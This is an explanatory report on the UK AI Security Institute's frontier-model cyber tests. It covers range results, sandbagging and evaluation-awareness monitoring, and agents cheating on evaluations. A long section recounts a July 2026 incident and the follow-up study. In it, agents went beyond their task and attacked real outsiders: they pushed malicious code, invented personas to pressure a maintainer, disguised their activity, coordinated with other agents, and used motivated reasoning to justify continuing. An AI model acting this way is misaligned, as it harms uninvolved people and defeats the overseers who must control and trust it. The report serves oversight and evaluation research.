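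Anthropic then produced a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The same article reports three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones instead of two.

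In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raises the implied growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. This might be a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

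Open-weight models were catching up too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so the gap is roughly how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

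### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but AISI did not deliberately leave a way into this one and gave it stronger security controls.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber Range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run.

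The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also quicker and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The models had three advantages that an ordinary attacker might not have. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because the safeguards were off, the result shows what someone could gain by getting past them, not what a customer can do with the public version. The lack of defenders may matter more, because an intrusion that lasts 15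 hours gives a good security team time to notice it. The test did not measure whether the models would have avoided detection.

It is harder to say how much the setup error helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, that alone was not enough to get in. The change since April is still striking, and Henry de Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". One model is now at 12 out of 12, so AISI will need a harder range to measure further progress, unless it compares models by time and cost.

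### Looking for bad behaviour

Most of these results measure capability, but AISI also tests propensity. In April 2026 it published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an update on how it tests the alignment of recent frontier models. A model that sabotaged safety research could spoil an experiment or hide a bad result, and people might then wrongly trust a later model. To test for this, researchers must give a model a chance to do harm without suggesting that it should. The result may depend heavily on the situation they choose.

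AISI's work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, suggests how much a search of transcripts can establish. Models could underperform when researchers told them to, so AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models doing so without being told. AISI found no model that wrote about intending to underperform.

Even with a perfect monitor, finding no cases in 2,700 would not rule out a rate of about one in 900. The monitor was also imperfect, because it could read only what a model wrote down. AISI also looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. This worked well on small models but was less accurate when a larger model had a complicated task that involved tools. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

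### Why a score can be wrong

An agent that reaches its token limit just before solving a task scores zero, the same as an agent that made no progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, showed that raising the limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. For instance, the estimate that cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

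A better scaffold, the software around the model, can have a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To solve a quarter of the tasks, AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used. A determined attacker might spend much longer than two weeks on such improvements.

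Cheating can make a score too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent might, for example, look up a published solution or find the flag in a file that the testers forgot to remove, and the automatic scorer would still give it full marks. Testers have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent used the skill they meant to measure. Some cheating does show a different skill, such as when an agent breaks into the scoring software.

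A model may also realise that it is being tested. When AISI looked for sandbagging in its old transcripts, it found a few cases in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows this much could behave well only during the test. That would invalidate a propensity test, and sandbagging could distort a capability test too.

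In capability tests, success is much stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a network and the transcript shows no cheating, it can break into that network under those conditions. If it fails, it might lack the ability, but the cause might also be a small budget, poor tools, a refusal or a fault in the test. The early version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their agents to help it recover from errors. Otherwise, they would have recorded some of those problems as a lack of skill.

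A model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when testers have ruled out other explanations, for example by raising the budget or trying a different scaffold. AISI acknowledged in the Trends Report that it often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them the largest possible budgets and did not always build special software for them. Its low scores are therefore best read as minimum estimates of what the models can do.

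## The July 2026 testing incident and outside assessments of the institute

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 actions that went beyond the agents' task, in ten of those runs.

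Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, and the GPT-5.6 Sol actions in one of 35. AISI catalogued no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long attack by a single agent, so the total does not show how many separate incidents occurred.

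### The attack and the response

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried and failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project to attack, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It picked one maintained by a real developer with no link to the test.

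The agent submitted a malicious code change and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and carried on. The maintainer never approved the code. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent kept going until it reached its token limit.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. This is a problem for the statistics as well as for safety, because a success rate over repeated runs assumes that one run does not help the next.

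AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some actions had a limited effect outside the test, and GitHub confirmed that some broke its terms of service. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI admitted that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

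### Causes and changes

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Both steps were common practice. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Such monitoring might have blocked the attack early.

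In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put a network off limits that the agents needed for the intended solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. But AISI also saw agents overstep in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

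AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. Before the incident, it was not clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In August it had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These checks may not catch every mistake, since the Zero Energy results from December also involved a setup error, though that one made the task easier.

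The institute also said it was auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's experience shows that such a search can miss cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had left out some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

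### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. On 23 October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers recreated the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code.

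An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they asked it what the attack would do.

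After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The fall from 25 to three still suggests that the explicit limits missing from the July test would have helped a lot but would not have been enough on their own.

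The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, even though the year was 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

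Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They hypothesise that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Motivated reasoning would also make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might accept the excuse.

To see how widespread the behaviour was, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges that each began with a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

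| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

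GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because the model might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5's zero is not very reassuring either, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. AISI's caution seems right, since both explanations fit these results.

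AISI had first published its simulations with GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, reporting that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs, though, Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the targets were real, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

In August AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and by October it was sharing the transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the most detailed accounts so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model.

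### A dangerous model or a badly run test?

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, also emphasized human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for the article *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the choices that made the incident possible. AISI declined the magazine's interview requests.

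Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He pointed out that agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful, although the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this. He called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn is not a completely detached judge, because Apollo builds its own tests with Inspect.

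There is good evidence for both views. The test conditions alone do not explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because it continued the attack in simulations that made the harm clear, where most other models behaved much better. But AISI's decisions allowed the attack to reach real people. The institute had published its findings on cheating four days before the activity began, so it already knew that agents look for routes their testers did not intend. AISI was generous to itself in describing the incident as behaviour it had surfaced "in a controlled evaluation", given that nobody was watching the agents live and the people they targeted had not agreed to take part.

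OpenAI responded that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". This is true of the models' public versions, but other organisations also run agents without the usual safeguards. On the day of AISI's disclosure, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had found similar incidents. Meta and Google have also disclosed cases.

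### Do developers fix what AISI finds?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity for Tech Policy Press in November 2026, call AISI "highly effective". Part of their evidence is the dozens of vulnerabilities that, according to DSIT's annual report, AISI found by testing models before release. AISI is part of DSIT, so the department is reporting on its own institute. The count also doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed, or whether developers would have found them anyway.

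The sharp rise in the time AISI needed to break biological safeguards is more encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from AISI rather than from the developers' own work. A better test would be to try the same attack before and after a fix that AISI had requested.

Some developers also let AISI examine protections their customers never see. In July 2026, the institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. This cooperation suggests the companies find the testing useful, although it does not show what they changed afterwards.

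Outside testing can reveal problems that a developer's overall results don't show. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations showed the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI was describing overall behaviour and AISI was testing one kind of attack during difficult cyber tasks.

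### Independence without legal powers

AISI needs developers' consent, but it has still published results that embarrass them. In its October study, it named Mythos 5 as the worst model, followed by GPT-6 Astra. The study relied on the companies for access to the models' full reasoning and for versions with the cyber filters off. AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

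AISI also cannot stop a release, however bad its findings. In its 2024 test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had weak safeguards and could match or beat experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had some tools. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded by calling dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". The business magazine Raconteur warned that AISI's findings are not binding and that companies need to assess AI systems for themselves.

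Cavanaugh and Camilleri saw the White House's request in September as evidence that the institute can no longer count on early access. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

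The government has so far favoured standards over new powers for AISI. In September the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely, and AISI is to play a key role. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that Narayan, the AI minister, also wants more done about unauthorised activity by agents. Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after every incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate failures in testing.

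Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more work that does not require early access to models. It could help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, especially systems used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could then certify those firms. It could also take on neglected research, such as ways to identify agents and trace their actions. This work would make AISI less dependent on a few American companies, but would not help it find a dangerous ability before a model's release.

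### Is the remit too narrow?

The 2023 founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope. Since the renaming, AISI has still published work outside security in the usual sense, including research on whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, and how much AI helps people at work. But none of its blog titles between the renaming and late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination, and someone who wants to know whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly will find little help there.

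Cavanaugh and Camilleri want ministers to widen the remit in a different direction, towards building up the British market for AI testing. They also warn AISI not to overstretch its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. AISI already funds research through its Alignment Project, which announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026. New partners brought the project's total funding to £27 million.

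### Influence at home and abroad

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI announced closer cooperation with the Australian institute in May 2026 and with Germany in June, and an international network of such bodies met in Seoul in July. These developments and the use of Inspect abroad are good evidence that other governments value AISI's approach, though they may also be copying its weaknesses.

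AISI and its American counterpart do not yet test models in the same way, and Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to this lack of standardisation. Different tests make more work for developers and may produce results that are hard to compare. Standards would also need to cover safety during testing. After the July incident, Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments.

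In Britain, AISI's results have directly affected the government's security advice. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Organisations can follow this advice whether or not developers change their models. The NCSC was not an outside assessor of the test, because it had reviewed the design of the range.
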